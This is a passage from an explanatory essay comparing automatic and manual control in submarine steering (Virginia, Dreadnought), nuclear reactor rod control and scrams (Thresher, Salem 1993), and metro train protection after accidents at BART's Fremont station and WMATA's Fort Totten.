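A drilled crew could do rather better than that. In a comment printed with the interview, Captain Edward Beach recalled his experiments with the diesel submarine *Amberjack* in 1948 and 1949. To simulate a jam, his planesman held the stern planes at full dive while the boat was pointed 30 degrees down at 15 knots. The crew reversed the propellers, blew the forward tanks, put the bow planes to full rise and used full rudder. *Amberjack* tipped to 47 degrees before starting to level off, and often stopped descending about 150 feet below where the jam had begun.

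Beach's crew had worked up to this gradually and knew the jam was coming. Their boat was also slow by later standards. The force on a jammed plane at 41 knots is about seven and a half times what it is at 15, so a few seconds of confusion would matter much more on an Alfa. Spassky's designers had in effect added a protection system to the steering. A machine that begins the recovery itself removes most of the delay while the crew notice and understand the jam. However, a false signal could send the boat shooting to the surface. Spassky didn't claim that the system solved the problem, and warned that a jam could still cause serious accidents.

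### How *Virginia* steers

The first *Virginia* went to sea in 2004, steered by a pilot and a co-pilot. *Putting the Man Back in the Loop*, by Hamburger, Miskimens and Truver, says the pair replace five watchstanders. An article from the Naval Submarine League counts four, and explains that the pair took over the jobs of the diving officer and the chief of the watch. Most of the published detail about the system comes from the Navy's manager for the programme, who described it in the League's *Alpha Sea Trials*.

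In automatic mode, a *Virginia* pilot enters a course and depth on a touch screen, and the computers move the rudder and both sets of planes to reach them. The pilot can choose a limited, normal or maximal response, all within preset limits. Manual mode also depends on electronics. Sensors read the position of the pilot's joystick, and the computers turn its movement into orders for the hydraulics, an arrangement called fly-by-wire. On earlier boats, the operator's stick worked the hydraulic valves.

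The boat no longer has the old mechanical-hydraulic backup. If it loses its main electrical supply, an emergency mode can position the stern control surfaces without the computers for about 30 minutes on battery power.

The computer system has four processing units that share and compare their data. When they detect a faulty component, the system switches automatically to a working copy. As Connor (1999) explained in *The Virginia Class*, the data lines that carry the pilot's commands also have spares. Of the several hundred signals that pass through the system, some have four channels, but others have two or only one. The programme manager called the software that monitors all this a major challenge.

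*Virginia*'s designers also dealt with the jam mechanically, by splitting the stern planes into an inner and an outer pair that are about equally effective. If one pair sticks at full dive, the other can move to full rise and roughly cancel its effect. The crew would then have little use of the stern planes, but the planes would no longer be forcing the boat down. This works whatever caused the jam, including a seized ram that redundant computers could not free.

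When the planes fail in automatic mode, a voice tells the crew to take manual control. Spassky had described nearly the opposite, a system in which the machine takes over from the crew. The American method is harder on the pilot, who must be ready to steer as soon as the planes fail, but the second pair of planes should give him more time. The programme manager wrote that the Navy had opened a new trainer ashore to keep operators proficient in manual steering, the skill that the planesmen on *Los Angeles* had lost.

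### The published record

On her first trials, *Virginia* had fifty deficiencies outside the propulsion plant, all minor according to the programme manager. During her second trials, at the edge of Hurricane Alex, automatic control held her at periscope depth, and she never broke the surface. "The operators love it," the programme manager wrote. Hamburger and colleagues report that USS *Hawaii*, on her first deployment in 2008, hovered for 35 hours in a difficult sea, and that her captain thought the system performed superbly.

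This praise is encouraging, particularly because many submariners of Giddings's day had refused to trust a computer at periscope depth in rough water. But nearly all of it comes from people who worked for the Navy, some of whom were responsible for the boats they praised. Their examples also concern steady depth-keeping, and a system that holds depth well through a hurricane can still fail badly when a plane sticks at 25 knots.

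*FY16 Navy Programs*, by the Pentagon's independent test office (DOT&E), reviews a later batch of the class. The unclassified summary lists sonar faults, including misleading marks on the displays and early hardware failures, but no steering faults. This is only weak evidence that the steering had none, because the detailed findings are classified and the review concentrated on new equipment such as the sonar.

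The *Virginia*'s commander, Todd Cramer, said in 2008 that the control room's 64 flat screens, each with several layers of information, held more than an average captain or officer of the deck could process. He wasn't complaining about the steering, but a crew that must first find the right screen will take longer to understand any failure.

### Britain's *Dreadnought*

Planesmen steer Britain's *Vanguard* missile submarines, which date from the 1980s, with aircraft-like sticks. In *Dreadnought-class submarines to get 'fly-by-wire' technology*, the Royal Navy describes the steering as manual and the job as demanding, particularly keeping a 16,000-tonne boat level. Pearson had reported one-man control with an autopilot in British boats since the early 1960s, so "manual" may simplify what a *Vanguard* planesman can do.

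The four boats of the *Dreadnought* class will replace them. Their control system, Active Vehicle Control Management, will handle heading, pitch, depth and buoyancy, and BAE Systems is adapting it from its aircraft controls. BAE's *Flight control technology set to dive underwater for marine mobility* (2021) promises "the highest levels of safety and reliability" and compares the system to those on modern airliners. The product is unfinished, however, and BAE published no failure rate with this claim. Experience with aircraft helps with redundant electronics, but it can't show how a 17,000-tonne submarine will behave with its hydroplanes stuck.

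Work began on the first boat, *Dreadnought*, in 2016 and on the second, *Valiant*, in 2019. *Dreadnought* was due at sea late this decade, according to New Atlas' *Britain's Dreadnought-class missile submarines will use fly-by-wire*. On that timetable, her control system has no operating record at sea as of 2026.

### What had changed since 1977

The trial system on *Los Angeles* ran on a single computer, so four computers are an improvement. But spare computers do little to protect against a common-cause failure, such as a mistake in a program that all four run.

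The Navy therefore created a certification programme for the steering software and the electronics that run it. It modelled the programme on SUBSAFE, which aims to prevent flooding and make sure that boats can recover from flooding or jammed planes. The *SUPSHIP Operations Manual* (2019), from NAVSEA, the command that buys the Navy's ships, says the newer programme covers *Virginia* and *Seawolf*. The programme must provide "maximum reasonable assurance" that the control system will neither cause a casualty nor prevent the crew from recovering from flooding or a jam. This is a much better test of the feared failure than Giddings's figure of one hour of repairs in 185 days, because it concerns what the system might do to the boat. But it sets no numerical limit like those aviation regulators use, so outsiders can't tell how much assurance the Navy considers reasonable.

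The rules are expensive because they also apply to every later change. In an abstract for the Navy SBIR programme, which funds research by small firms, a contractor called repeated certification a significant part of the system's lifetime cost. The firm was offering a way to reduce that cost, but its claim is plausible for a boat whose software will change for decades.

The Navy also had a financial reason to want automation. According to Hamburger and colleagues, up to 70 per cent of a ship's or submarine's lifetime cost relates directly or indirectly to people. On *Los Angeles*, the helmsmen and planesmen had stayed at their stations while the computer steered, so the trial saved no wages. *Virginia*'s planners could remove those stations from the design. Its whole crew was only slightly smaller, at 134 people compared with 141 on the latest *Los Angeles*-class boats. A committee had found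 that 118 were enough at sea, but work in port required another 16.

Attitudes also changed, though it is hard to say whether this was a cause or a result. The first eight *Virginia* pilots in training were officers and senior chief petty officers, each required to spend at least 200 hours in a simulator, according to StrategyPage's *Submarines* (2003). Leonard had complained in 1987 that American officers did not handle the controls, and now some of them were learning to. But sailors have less opportunity to reject a new steering system when they join a boat that has no older one to go back to.

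The Navy also could not easily switch to steering *Virginia* without computers. In 1977 it could disconnect the computer, and crews would still have the steering system they had always used. On *Virginia* it could forbid automatic mode and make the pilots use the joystick, but their commands would still pass through the same processors. The only mode that bypasses the computers is for emergencies, and it moves only the stern surfaces.

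## Reactors that shut down automatically and are run by hand

American submariners who would not trust a computer to steer served on boats whose instruments could shut down the reactor without anyone's approval. This rapid shutdown, called a scram, is done by driving in the control rods. In the 1986 forum discussion where Spencer described the Navy's distrust of autopilots, another contributor claimed that a scram was the only thing a Navy reactor's automatic systems could do without a person. He had heard this from a co-worker who had served in both the Navy and civilian programmes, so it is hearsay. But it fits a wider pattern in which designers let automatic systems cut a reactor's power at once and are much more careful about letting them raise it.

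### How fast power can rise

A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. If k is the size of each generation of neutrons relative to the one before, power holds steady at k = 1. Control rods absorb neutrons, so withdrawing them raises k. Engineers measure the surplus as reactivity:

reactivity = (k − 1) ÷ k.

In an ordinary water-cooled reactor, a generation of neutrons lasts about a ten-thousandth of a second or less. If every neutron appeared immediately, even a tiny surplus would send power up faster than anyone could follow. But about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 appear late, from fragments that take up to a minute or so to decay. Below a reactivity of 0.65 per cent, the chain reaction can't grow without these delayed neutrons, so the delay limits how fast power rises. Above that level, the immediate neutrons alone are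 enough for the chain reaction to grow, and the delay no longer holds it back.

| Reactivity added | Time for power to double |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 38 s |
| 0.3% | about 5 s |
| 0.5% | about 0.8 s |
| 0.75% | a few hundredths of a second |

These times are calculated from standard values for uranium-235. Five times as much reactivity makes power double nearly fifty times as fast, so an operator may have plenty of time to correct the mistake after withdrawing the rods slightly too far, but no time after withdrawing them much too far.

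The table leaves out the effects of heat. As the fuel and water warm up, they normally reduce the reactivity, which can end a small rise in power without intervention. At start-up, however, a reactor may be producing only a millionth of its full power, too little to warm them much. Power must double twenty times to reach full power, which takes nearly 13 minutes at a reactivity of 0.1 per cent but only 17 seconds at 0.5 per cent. The regulator's review plan therefore has a separate section for this case, the NRC's *Uncontrolled Control Rod Assembly Withdrawal from a Subcritical or Low Power Startup*. Its reviewers consider the withdrawal of a whole group of rods in a pressurised-water reactor, and of a single rod in a boiling-water reactor.

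Even where people raise a reactor's power by hand, a machine may restrict how they do it. A 1973 review in the NRC's files considered what would happen if an operator withdrew a control rod out of sequence and a rod then dropped out of the core. The reactivity could exceed 1.31 per cent, twice the level at which the chain reaction can sustain itself without delayed neutrons, and the energy in the fuel could pass 280 calories per gram, the limit for such an accident. To prevent this, the plant had a rod worth minimiser, which helped operators avoid withdrawing rods in the wrong order.

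Inserting rods is much simpler. In many pressurised-water reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, and cutting the current lets them fall. Boiling-water reactors push theirs up from below. At the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, the NRC required every rod to move from fully withdrawn to almost fully inserted in under seven seconds. An unnecessary scram is costly, but withdrawing rods when they should stay in can damage fuel. The safety report for the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, *PBAPS UFSAR* (2019), reflects this difference by listing the "reactor manual control system" among the systems for generating power and the automatic protection system among those for safety.

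Spencer doubted that people are better than machines at raising power, and none of this proves that they are. He thought people coped better with unforeseen situations if they understood the equipment, but were less reliable than a machine when they merely followed a gauge, because they got bored when things went well and frightened when they didn't. He attributed the Navy's outstanding reactor safety record to careful construction and training, and suggested that distrust of automation had helped by making people cautious. He had no data to separate these causes, and in a later message he acknowledged some doubt about whether the reactor was blameless in the loss of USS *Thresher*.

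### The loss of *Thresher*

*Thresher*, the first of a new class of attack submarines, sank on 10 April 1963 about 220 miles east of Cape Cod, in more than 8,000 feet of water. All 129 people aboard died. Nobody had established a specific cause by 1987, according to Callaghan's thesis of that year, *Effects of the USS Thresher Disaster upon Submarine Safety and Deep-Submergence Capabilities*, which is based partly on interviews with naval officers. In their last messages, the crew reported a "minor" problem. People on the rescue ship *Skylark* then heard *Thresher* blowing air into her ballast tanks.

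Unlike a power station, a submarine can sink when its reactor shuts down. The reactor makes the steam that turns the propeller, and while the submarine is moving, its planes can lift it even if it is heavier than the water it displaces. A scram makes the reactor safe but stops its supply of heat, and a heavy submarine that loses speed will sink unless it can empty its ballast tanks.

After a court of inquiry, the Navy said publicly that a pipe fitting in the engine room had probably given way. Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), an authorised history, gives a fuller account, which Roseborough, a retired Navy captain, summarised in a review. In this account, a pipe carrying sea water burst at depth and sprayed the reactor's electrical controls. The reactor scrammed and the boat lost propulsion. The crew tried to blow the ballast tanks, but the high-pressure air cooled so sharply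 as it expanded that its moisture froze in the valves and blocked the flow. The Navy had raised the air system's pressure from 3,000 to 4,500 pounds per square inch without testing it at depth.

Some evidence makes a burst pipe plausible. In a drill eight days before the sea trials began, the crew took twenty minutes to find and isolate a simulated leak. An estimated 14 per cent of the boat's silver-brazed pipe joints were "below standard", although Callaghan cautioned that nobody had clearly defined the phrase.

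Norman Polmar, whose *Death of the Thresher* appeared in 1964, thought the trouble had begun with the diving planes or the propulsion. He reasoned that the captain could have gained as much lift from speed and the planes as from blowing his tanks, so his decision to blow them suggested he had lost one or the other. By 1986 Polmar had settled on a loss of propulsion. Rear Admiral Lawson Ramage, who had commanded the Atlantic submarine force when *Thresher* sank, agreed, saying, "They were dead as soon as they lost power."

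In this account the flood need not come first. An electrical fault, for example, could shut down the reactor while the engine room was still dry. The word "minor" fits such a fault better than it fits sea water bursting into the boat, unless the captain had not yet learned how bad the leak was. But a crew would also blow the tanks in a flood, so the sound that reached *Skylark* fits both accounts. The loss of *Thresher* was certainly an accident, but the fatal scram is an inference, because it remains unproven whether the reactor scrammed before any water came in, afterward, or at all.

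The court had nonetheless considered the reactor. According to Callaghan, its proceedings raised the concern that a crew might need too long to recover from a scram, and the point that operating procedures should let the crew use the heat still in the cooling system for emergency propulsion. That heat could keep making steam for a while after the chain reaction stopped. The court first intended to include both points in its findings, but Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, seems to have persuaded it to leave them out.

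Rickover emphatically denied that a loss of nuclear propulsion had started the disaster, and called it "incomprehensible" to argue that his procedures were rigid enough to have contributed to it. He said operators had to follow the standard procedures in normal conditions, but in an emergency he expected them to use their own judgement and put the ship first. This policy relies heavily on the judgement of an operator who has been drilled to follow procedures and may have a minute or two to decide when to depart from them.

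According to Roseborough, Rickover later acted to shorten the time needed to restart a reactor. This suggests he thought the old restart time had mattered, though he could have wanted a faster restart whatever had sunk *Thresher*. Roseborough gave no times for the old and new procedures. Duncan had spent eight years in an office at Rickover's headquarters, and the reviewer suspected that Rickover had controlled what Duncan learned there, so his history is not an independent check on Rickover's account.

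A faster restart keeps the automatic scram but shortens the shutdown that follows. Removing the scram would have kept the propeller turning in some emergencies but exposed the crew to a damaged reactor in others.

### Making sure a reactor stops

On land, engineers worry more about a reactor that fails to shut down. The NRC's *Issue 75*, on the consequences of a failed scram (emergency shutdown) at the Salem plant in New Jersey, warned that such a failure could break the cooling circuit or distort emergency cooling valves badly enough for the core to melt.

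The NRC responded by requiring more automation, and in July 1983 it told plant owners what to change. According to its *Issue 115*, reactors from two manufacturers needed an automatic signal to a second tripping device on the breakers that cut power to the rods. A later rule required Westinghouse plants to have separate equipment that would stop the turbine and start an emergency supply of water to the steam generators, independently of the normal scram system. For new boiling-water reactors, the NRC required the backup shutdown system, which injects a neutron-absorbing liquid, to start automatically instead of waiting for an operator, which the people who had petitioned for stronger backup systems had not requested.

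### Automatic rods above 90 per cent power

Automatic systems also raise power at some civilian plants. In a Westinghouse pressurised-water reactor, operators withdraw the shutdown rods by hand before the chain reaction becomes self-sustaining, and those rods then stay out, ready for a scram. According to an NRC training manual, the automatic system can move only the control rods, which it inserts when the coolant is hotter than its target and withdraws when it is colder. The NRC described automatic control of these rods as normal at one plant, so "run by hand" fits start-up at such plants better than routine operation.

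In 1979 Westinghouse warned the NRC that this system could make a small fault worse. The fault begins when a control rod accidentally falls into the core. Power drops, most steeply near the fallen rod. If the detector that guides the automatic system is close by, it reads lower than the core average. The system then withdraws other rods, and power climbs past its original level. Because the fallen rod has also made the distribution of power uneven, some fuel produces more heat than average. Steam may then blanket the hottest fuel and keep the water from cooling it properly. Engineers call this departure from nucleate boiling and set limits to prevent it.

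Newer Westinghouse plants had a protection circuit that would catch many of these events by ordering a scram within two or three seconds if power fell too quickly. But a rod that absorbed few neutrons might not reduce power fast enough to trigger it. The automatic control system could then push the power too high during the next minute or so.

Westinghouse proposed a temporary restriction, and the NRC accepted it. Above 90 per cent power, operators had to control the rods by hand or keep them almost fully withdrawn, which left the automatic system little room to raise power. The restriction covered 47 reactors, some not yet built. It withdrew automatic control only in the conditions where the fault could do harm, and was adopted because of a calculation rather than an accident.

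Manual control was safer here mainly because nothing would move the rods after the drop. Power would recover slightly, but too little to cause a problem. The restriction prevented the automatic system's wrong response without requiring an operator to diagnose the fault within a minute or respond correctly.

In March 1983 the NRC let owners lift the restriction if they could show that their reactor would either scram or stay within its fuel limits. They had to repeat the analysis for each load of fuel, and the restriction remained for any load without an acceptable analysis. The NRC did not consider the plants' earlier tests sufficient. When engineers dropped rods on purpose during start-up trials, the reactors had generally scrammed as expected, but the trials had not adequately tested the detector on which the worst case depended.

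### Salem, 1993

On 27 May 1993, operators at Salem Unit 2 were starting the reactor after refuelling. They began by withdrawing a group of shutdown rods. The counter that showed how far the rods should have moved reached 20 steps, but the instruments that measured their actual positions still read zero. An operator stopped the withdrawal and ordered the rods back in. As the counter ran down to zero, one rod moved out instead and stopped at 15 steps, about 7 per cent of its full travel. The crew pulled the fuses for its power supply, and the rod dropped back into the core.

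In *Rod Control System Design Basis Concern (both Salem Units)* (1993), the plant's owner, Public Service Electric and Gas, traced the fault to a spread connector pin that had left a protective diode out of the circuit. Voltage spikes from the step counters then destroyed chips on two circuit cards. Three magnetic coils normally move a rod one step at a time by gripping, lifting and holding it in a precise order, but the damaged cards switched on all three together. All eight rods in the group received this signal, and the most likely result was that all eight would move out. Only one did, which the company attributed to small manufacturing differences. Westinghouse had just refurbished the rod control system to prevent failures in ageing cards.

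Salem's safety case had assumed that a single rod could withdraw only after several failures. One failed card now seemed to be enough, so the company moved the event from "infrequent faults" to "faults of moderate frequency". Every Westinghouse pressurised-water reactor in the United States except Haddam Neck had the same rod control system. On 21 June the regulator, the NRC, sent the owners of all these reactors *Rod Control System Failure and Withdrawal of Rod Control Cluster Assemblies* (1993), better known as Generic Letter 93-04, which gave them 45 days to explain whether their plants still met the terms of their licences.

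The letter was urgent, but the NRC did not think the danger was high. The scram system was separate from the faulty electronics and would still work. In the worst cases, conservative calculations showed fewer than 5 per cent of the fuel rods exceeding the boiling limit, with no risk to the cooling circuit or the containment building. But US design rules do not allow any single malfunction of the control system to take fuel past its limits. Many plants also adjusted their control rods daily, so a hidden fault had many opportunities to take effect.

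Changing to manual control would not have repaired the fault. The operator at Salem was moving the rods by hand when it appeared, and his commands went through the same cards that automatic commands would have used. Manual control did have two advantages. The rods would move only when somebody used the switch, and that person was likely to be watching the instruments. In automatic mode, a change in temperature or turbine load could move the rods while the operator was busy with something else. On 8 June the company sent the NRC a case for keeping Salem's other reactor running with its rods in manual control, but that reactor tripped the same day and stayed shut down until the NRC authorised a restart. It was back on the grid on 20 June.

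The letter did not tell owners to turn off automatic rod control. Salem changed the order of its start-up instead. Operators would withdraw the rods while the cooling water contained plenty of boron, which absorbs neutrons, and then dilute the boron until the chain reaction became self-sustaining. Dilution is slow, and if a rod moved the wrong way while the rods were being withdrawn, the reactor would still be well short of starting.

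Indian Point 3, north of New York City, already operated in a similar way at power. Beedle (1993) told the NRC in *Response to Generic Letter 93-04* that the plant normally ran with all its rods out and made slow adjustments with boron. Its step counters also clicked in the control room whenever a rod moved, a simple way to help operators notice movement sooner. The plant's managers promised to test each group of rods by moving it before restarting and to teach operators about the Salem fault.

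Westinghouse's new calculations were more reassuring than the first ones. The company said the older methods had treated the core too simply, and a three-dimensional model showed that even the worst uneven withdrawal would not take the fuel past the boiling limit. The summary that Beedle attached still had the placeholder "(Plant Name)" in its conclusion for each owner to fill in, although the method did include separate calculations for each plant.

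The owners still planned to remove the fault by changing the timing of the currents so that a damaged card could not withdraw rods unevenly, and to test the signals at each refuelling. According to the NRC's *Summary of Meeting on March 9, 1994, Regarding Westinghouse Owners Group* (1994), trials of the new timing at the South Texas plant did not go as expected, and the regulator called the owners in to explain. At Salem, a later NRC inspection found that the repaired systems had run reliably since June 1993, with one failed card on each reactor. Kinkel (1998), in *Generic Letter 93-04*, reported that Indian Point 2 completed its modification during a refuelling shutdown that ended in July 1997, four years after the rod at Salem moved the wrong way.

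## Metro trains returned to manual driving in San Francisco and Washington

The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs the capital's Metro, switched its trains to manual driving after a collision killed nine people near Fort Totten station in June 2009. The train operators' speed limits still came from the kind of equipment that had failed to detect a stopped train, much as an operator moving the control rods by hand at the Salem reactor still sent his commands through the faulty cards. WMATA began a system-wide return to automatic driving in December 2024. San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) also had trouble detecting trains in the 1970s, and responded by keeping them much further apart.

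### Driving trains and keeping them apart

On both railways, the control system is automatic train operation (ATO), which starts the train, holds its speed and stops it at the platform. The protection system is automatic train protection (ATP), which detects where the trains are, sets a speed limit for each one and keeps them apart. *Reliability Improvement of BART Train Control* (Turner, 1978) reports that BART's train protection resembled that of other railways, and that the new features were in the automatic driving and in the central computer that managed the timetable.

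Under automatic control, staff were still expected to monitor the machines and act as "the ultimate safety backup", according to *Automatic Train Control in Rail Rapid Transit*, the Office of Technology Assessment's 1976 report to Congress.

Washington's trains can run in three modes:

| Mode | Who drives | Automatic protection |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | ATO | On |
| Manual with speed protection | Operator | On |
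| Manual with protection cut out | Operator | Off |

Operators use the last mode only when broken equipment rules out the other two.

To detect trains, engineers divide the track into blocks, each with its own track circuit. In Washington the blocks range from 39 to 1,565 feet long. A transmitter at one end of the block sends an electrical signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. While the signal arrives, it energizes a relay, a kind of electrical switch, and the block counts as empty. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the relay loses power and the block counts as occupied. ATP then sends a speed command through the rails to the train in that block, and lower speed commands, down to zero, to any train close behind.

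Most faults in this arrangement are safe. A broken wire or a dead transmitter also cuts off the signal, so the relay drops and trains stop even if the block is empty. The dangerous fault is a false signal that reaches the receiver while a train is in the block, because it holds the relay up and the system fails to detect the train.

### The overrun at Fremont

BART had been carrying passengers for three weeks when a train overran Fremont station on 2 October 1972 and ran into a sandpile put there to stop runaway trains. A few people were injured and nobody died. Two accounts agree that the train received a false command but blame different components. Friedlander (1975), in *Fixing BART*, blamed a crystal oscillator, which produces a steady frequency, for sending the wrong speed command. An encyclopedia article, *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, blames a short circuit in a transistor and adds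 that the train sped up when it should have slowed down.

Turner's description of the cars shows how a wrong frequency could have this effect. The track sent each train a six-digit binary code, such as 100101 for 27 mph or 100111 for 70 mph. Because those two codes differ by only one digit, the car accepted a command only if two successive copies matched. It then switched on an oscillator whose frequency represented the commanded speed. Other circuits compared that frequency with one from the wheels. If the oscillator ran at the frequency for 70 mph when the command was 27 mph, a train travelling at 27 mph would seem to be 43 mph too slow, and the controls would apply power. Comparing the two copies of the code would not catch this error, because it arose after that check.

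Some circuits served both driving and overspeed protection, so one fault could have misdirected both. BART responded mostly by adding equipment. From 1974 it fitted a separate monitor to check each train's speed against the commanded speed, and by 1978 the cars had two channels for measuring speed error and braked if the channels disagreed. BART credits the accident with leading to a redesign of its train control.

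### Two miles between trains

The investigations after Fremont also raised doubts about train detection, which had not caused the accident. Friedlander reported in *Bigger bugs in Bart?* that a study by the research institute Battelle had identified potentially unsafe conditions that could arise if several detection circuits failed at once. BART later received reports that its protection system was losing track of trains.

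It responded with an extra separation rule, enforced by the central computer, that kept trains one station apart, which averaged about two miles on BART. The rule was still in force when Turner wrote in June 1978, more than five years after the accident.

The rule made every breakdown more disruptive. It did not allow trains in both directions to share one track around an obstruction, so one train with faulty controls slowed the whole line until staff moved it to a siding or a yard. BART's designers had wanted automation to remove the small variations in timing that human drivers cause. Turner thought the safety and reliability problems had restricted service far more than those variations would have.

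Still, the restriction suited the fault because it normally kept a wide gap behind a train that disappeared from the detection system, regardless of how the next train was driven. BART was also preparing a more precise backup called Sequential Occupancy and Release. Design work had begun in 1973. As the name implies, such a system records a train's entry into a block and does not release the block until the train is detected further along. This was probably the "million-dollar" backup that Friedlander described in 1975. It was about to enter service when Turner wrote, so BART was easing a restriction by adding automation.

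### How a train disappeared near Fort Totten

Washington's protection system had no such memory and calculated speed commands only from where the track circuits showed trains at that instant. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, explained the consequences in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

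On 17 June 2009, technicians replaced part of the track circuit in a 738-foot block near Fort Totten. To get a strong enough signal through the new part, they raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent, which was within its design limits. At that setting, an amplifier in the transmitter gave off stray pulses, a fault called parasitic oscillation. The pulses reached the receiver through the metal equipment rack instead of the rails. They matched the real signal closely enough to keep the relay energised, so the system treated the block as empty even when a train was in it. Investigators later found that the same equipment detected trains properly at 30 and 60 per cent.

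The system failed to detect almost every train that crossed the block in the next five days, and no operator reported a problem. ATP sends speed commands only to blocks where it detects a train, and a train that receives none defaults to a speed limit of zero. The trains therefore began to brake, coasted into the next block, were detected again and carried on. Operators were used to brief losses of speed commands in heavy traffic. The control centre received about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, and its software cleared them after a minute if nobody responded.

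On the afternoon of 22 June, train 214 entered the block too slowly to coast through. Its operator was driving by hand and had slowed to about 25 mph, below the 45 he was allowed, because another train was ahead. When his speed command fell to zero, the train stopped entirely inside the faulty block. He assumed the train ahead was the reason and waited for it to move.

Train 112 was following him in automatic mode:

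| Time | What happened to train 112 |
|---|---|
| 4:56:41 pm | Its speed command fell from 55 mph to zero |
| About 4:57:03 | It stopped |
| 4:57:20 | Its command returned to 55 mph, and it began to accelerate |
| By 4:58:08 | It hit train 214 at about 49 mph |

Train 112 had at most 48 seconds between restarting and the collision, and automatic train protection (ATP) was commanding 55 mph throughout. The rear car of train 214 cut into the front car of train 112 and destroyed about 63 feet of its occupant space. All nine people killed, including the operator, were on train 112. Its cars were the oldest in the fleet, and in 2006 the NTSB had urged WMATA to strengthen them or retire them early.

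### What the operator could see

Investigators restaged the approach with similar trains at the same time of day. Because the track curves there, an operator could have seen part of the stopped train from 1,180 feet away, but all of it only from 470 feet. At 50 mph, a train covers 470 feet in just over six seconds. The NTSB calculated that if the operator had hit the emergency brake the instant the stopped train came into full view, her train would still have struck it at about 24 mph. If she had braked three seconds later, the impact would have been at 44 mph.

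Those figures imply that her train needed roughly 600 feet to stop from 50 mph. By that estimate, she had about eight seconds between her first partial view and the last point where braking could have prevented the collision. In that time she had to work out, from a glimpse around a curve, that the other train was not moving and that her own would not brake for it. She had just told her passengers that they were waiting for a train ahead, and the return of the speed command suggested that it had gone. She pressed the emergency button, but an impact at 49 mph suggests that the brakes had little time to work.

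Automation bias may also have slowed the driver's reaction. She had been driving for only a few months, but during rush hours on a busy line she would have seen the system stop and restart her train correctly many times, and the NTSB thought she had probably come to trust it.

Human backup had worked in the same city four years earlier. On 7 June 2005, a track circuit in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn failed to detect two stopped trains, one after the other. Both times, the operator of the next train, which was running in automatic mode, saw the train ahead and braked. One train stopped an estimated 50 feet short and the other an estimated 20 feet short.

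WMATA's engineers quickly traced these near misses to the track circuit and replaced all its parts, but never established why it had failed. When investigators tested the old parts in 2009, they found the same kind of parasitic oscillation as at Fort Totten. According to the records, the circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988.

The engineers had also learned in 2005 that a faulty circuit could pass a test at either end of a block but fail to detect a train in the middle. They issued a bulletin telling technicians to lay a test connection across the rails in the middle as well. This test would have exposed the Fort Totten fault within a day of the repair, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it. The NTSB had warned WMATA after a 1996 collision that it distributed safety information poorly.

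A formal safety analysis might also have caught the problem, but the one WMATA commissioned in 1980 did not consider track circuit faults. After Fremont, the board's study *Safety Methodology in Rail Rapid Transit System Development* had recommended abandoning the fail-safe concept in favour of a more organised approach to safety. A fail-safe design protects only against the failures its designers have thought of.

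### Whether manual driving addressed the fault

After the collision, WMATA switched all its trains to manual driving with speed protection. (In contrast, Congress had required automatic train stopping on main-line railways the previous year, after a collision at Chatsworth, California.) The NTSB concluded that the faulty circuit would have failed to detect trains whether a person or a computer was driving them. Train 214 was being driven manually when the circuit failed to detect it.

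If the operator of train 112 had also been driving by hand, her console would have shown a limit of zero, and she would have stopped. At 4:57:20 it would have shown 55 mph, and ATP would have let her accelerate all the way to the undetected train.

Manual driving might still have helped by making her more cautious. An operator who expects to catch up with the train ahead may well drive more slowly, as the operator of train 214 did. By the same rough estimate, her train would have needed only about 300 feet to stop from 35 mph, so she could have waited for a full view of the other train and still avoided it. She would also have had more reason to watch the track. So the switch to manual driving probably made such a collision somewhat less likely or less severe, but only if operators drove more slowly than their consoles allowed.

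Slow driving also contributed to the accident, since train 214 would probably have coasted out of the faulty block if it had been moving faster. This is a weak argument against manual driving because, as the NTSB pointed out, congestion can slow an automatic train too.

Returning to manual driving was a sensible emergency precaution, because WMATA had about 3,000 track circuits and at first could not know how many might fail to detect a train. But other measures dealt with the fault more directly. WMATA imposed an absolute block around the accident site, which let only one train at a time into a long section of track. It also began checking its records twice a day for trains that had disappeared from detection. By the end of 2009 it had tested every track circuit and found 82 with stray pulses in both transmitter and receiver. Eight of these had pulses strong enough to require correction.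 The NTSB recommended removing all the modules of that generation.

After those tests, the original fault was a weaker reason to keep ATO off. Trains' *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns* reports that investigators had found ATO was not to blame, and that it stayed off while WMATA dealt with other safety problems. The NTSB had found many, including poor maintenance, weak oversight and what it called a lack of a safety culture. These problems gave WMATA reason to be careful about restoring ATO.

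### The cost of manual driving

Before the restart, WMATA's *Rail Operations and Safety Update* estimated that automatic driving would cut up to 2.2 minutes from a Red Line run and let the agency provide the service with two fewer trains. WMATA expected to save 7.4 minutes of a 70-minute run by also restoring automatic doors and the line's design speeds, so ending manual driving accounted for less than a third of the expected saving. WMATA made these forecasts while arguing for the change.

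Before the accident, the operator of train 214 often refused to use automatic mode because he didn't trust it to stop with the whole train inside the station. When he drove by hand, he fell behind schedule and delayed the trains behind him, so his managers sent him for retraining. After the accident, WMATA told all operators to pull forward to the marker for eight-car trains, even if their own train was shorter. A single stopping point is easier to remember and reduces the risk of opening doors outside the platform.

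Operators can also pass red signals. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, the city's rail regulator, reviewed several such events in *Red Signal Overrun Events Presented at May 13 2025 Public Meeting* (2025). WMATA planned to prevent more of them through better procedures, tools and training, which suggests that human error played a large part. The events are an imperfect measure of the risk of manual driving, because the Red Line had returned to automatic operation by then.

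Manual driving also raised safety concerns. In February 2024 the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission ordered WMATA to improve the training of the staff who certified its operators. A 2022 peer review by the transit industry's association had concluded that automatic operation would make the system safer.

### Automatic driving returns

WMATA needed the commission's approval to restart automatic driving, and the commission gave it in stages. After reviewing the Red Line's safety certification, it approved automatic driving and higher speeds there on 9 December 2024. Trains began running automatically six days later. Each of the other lines needed a further review.

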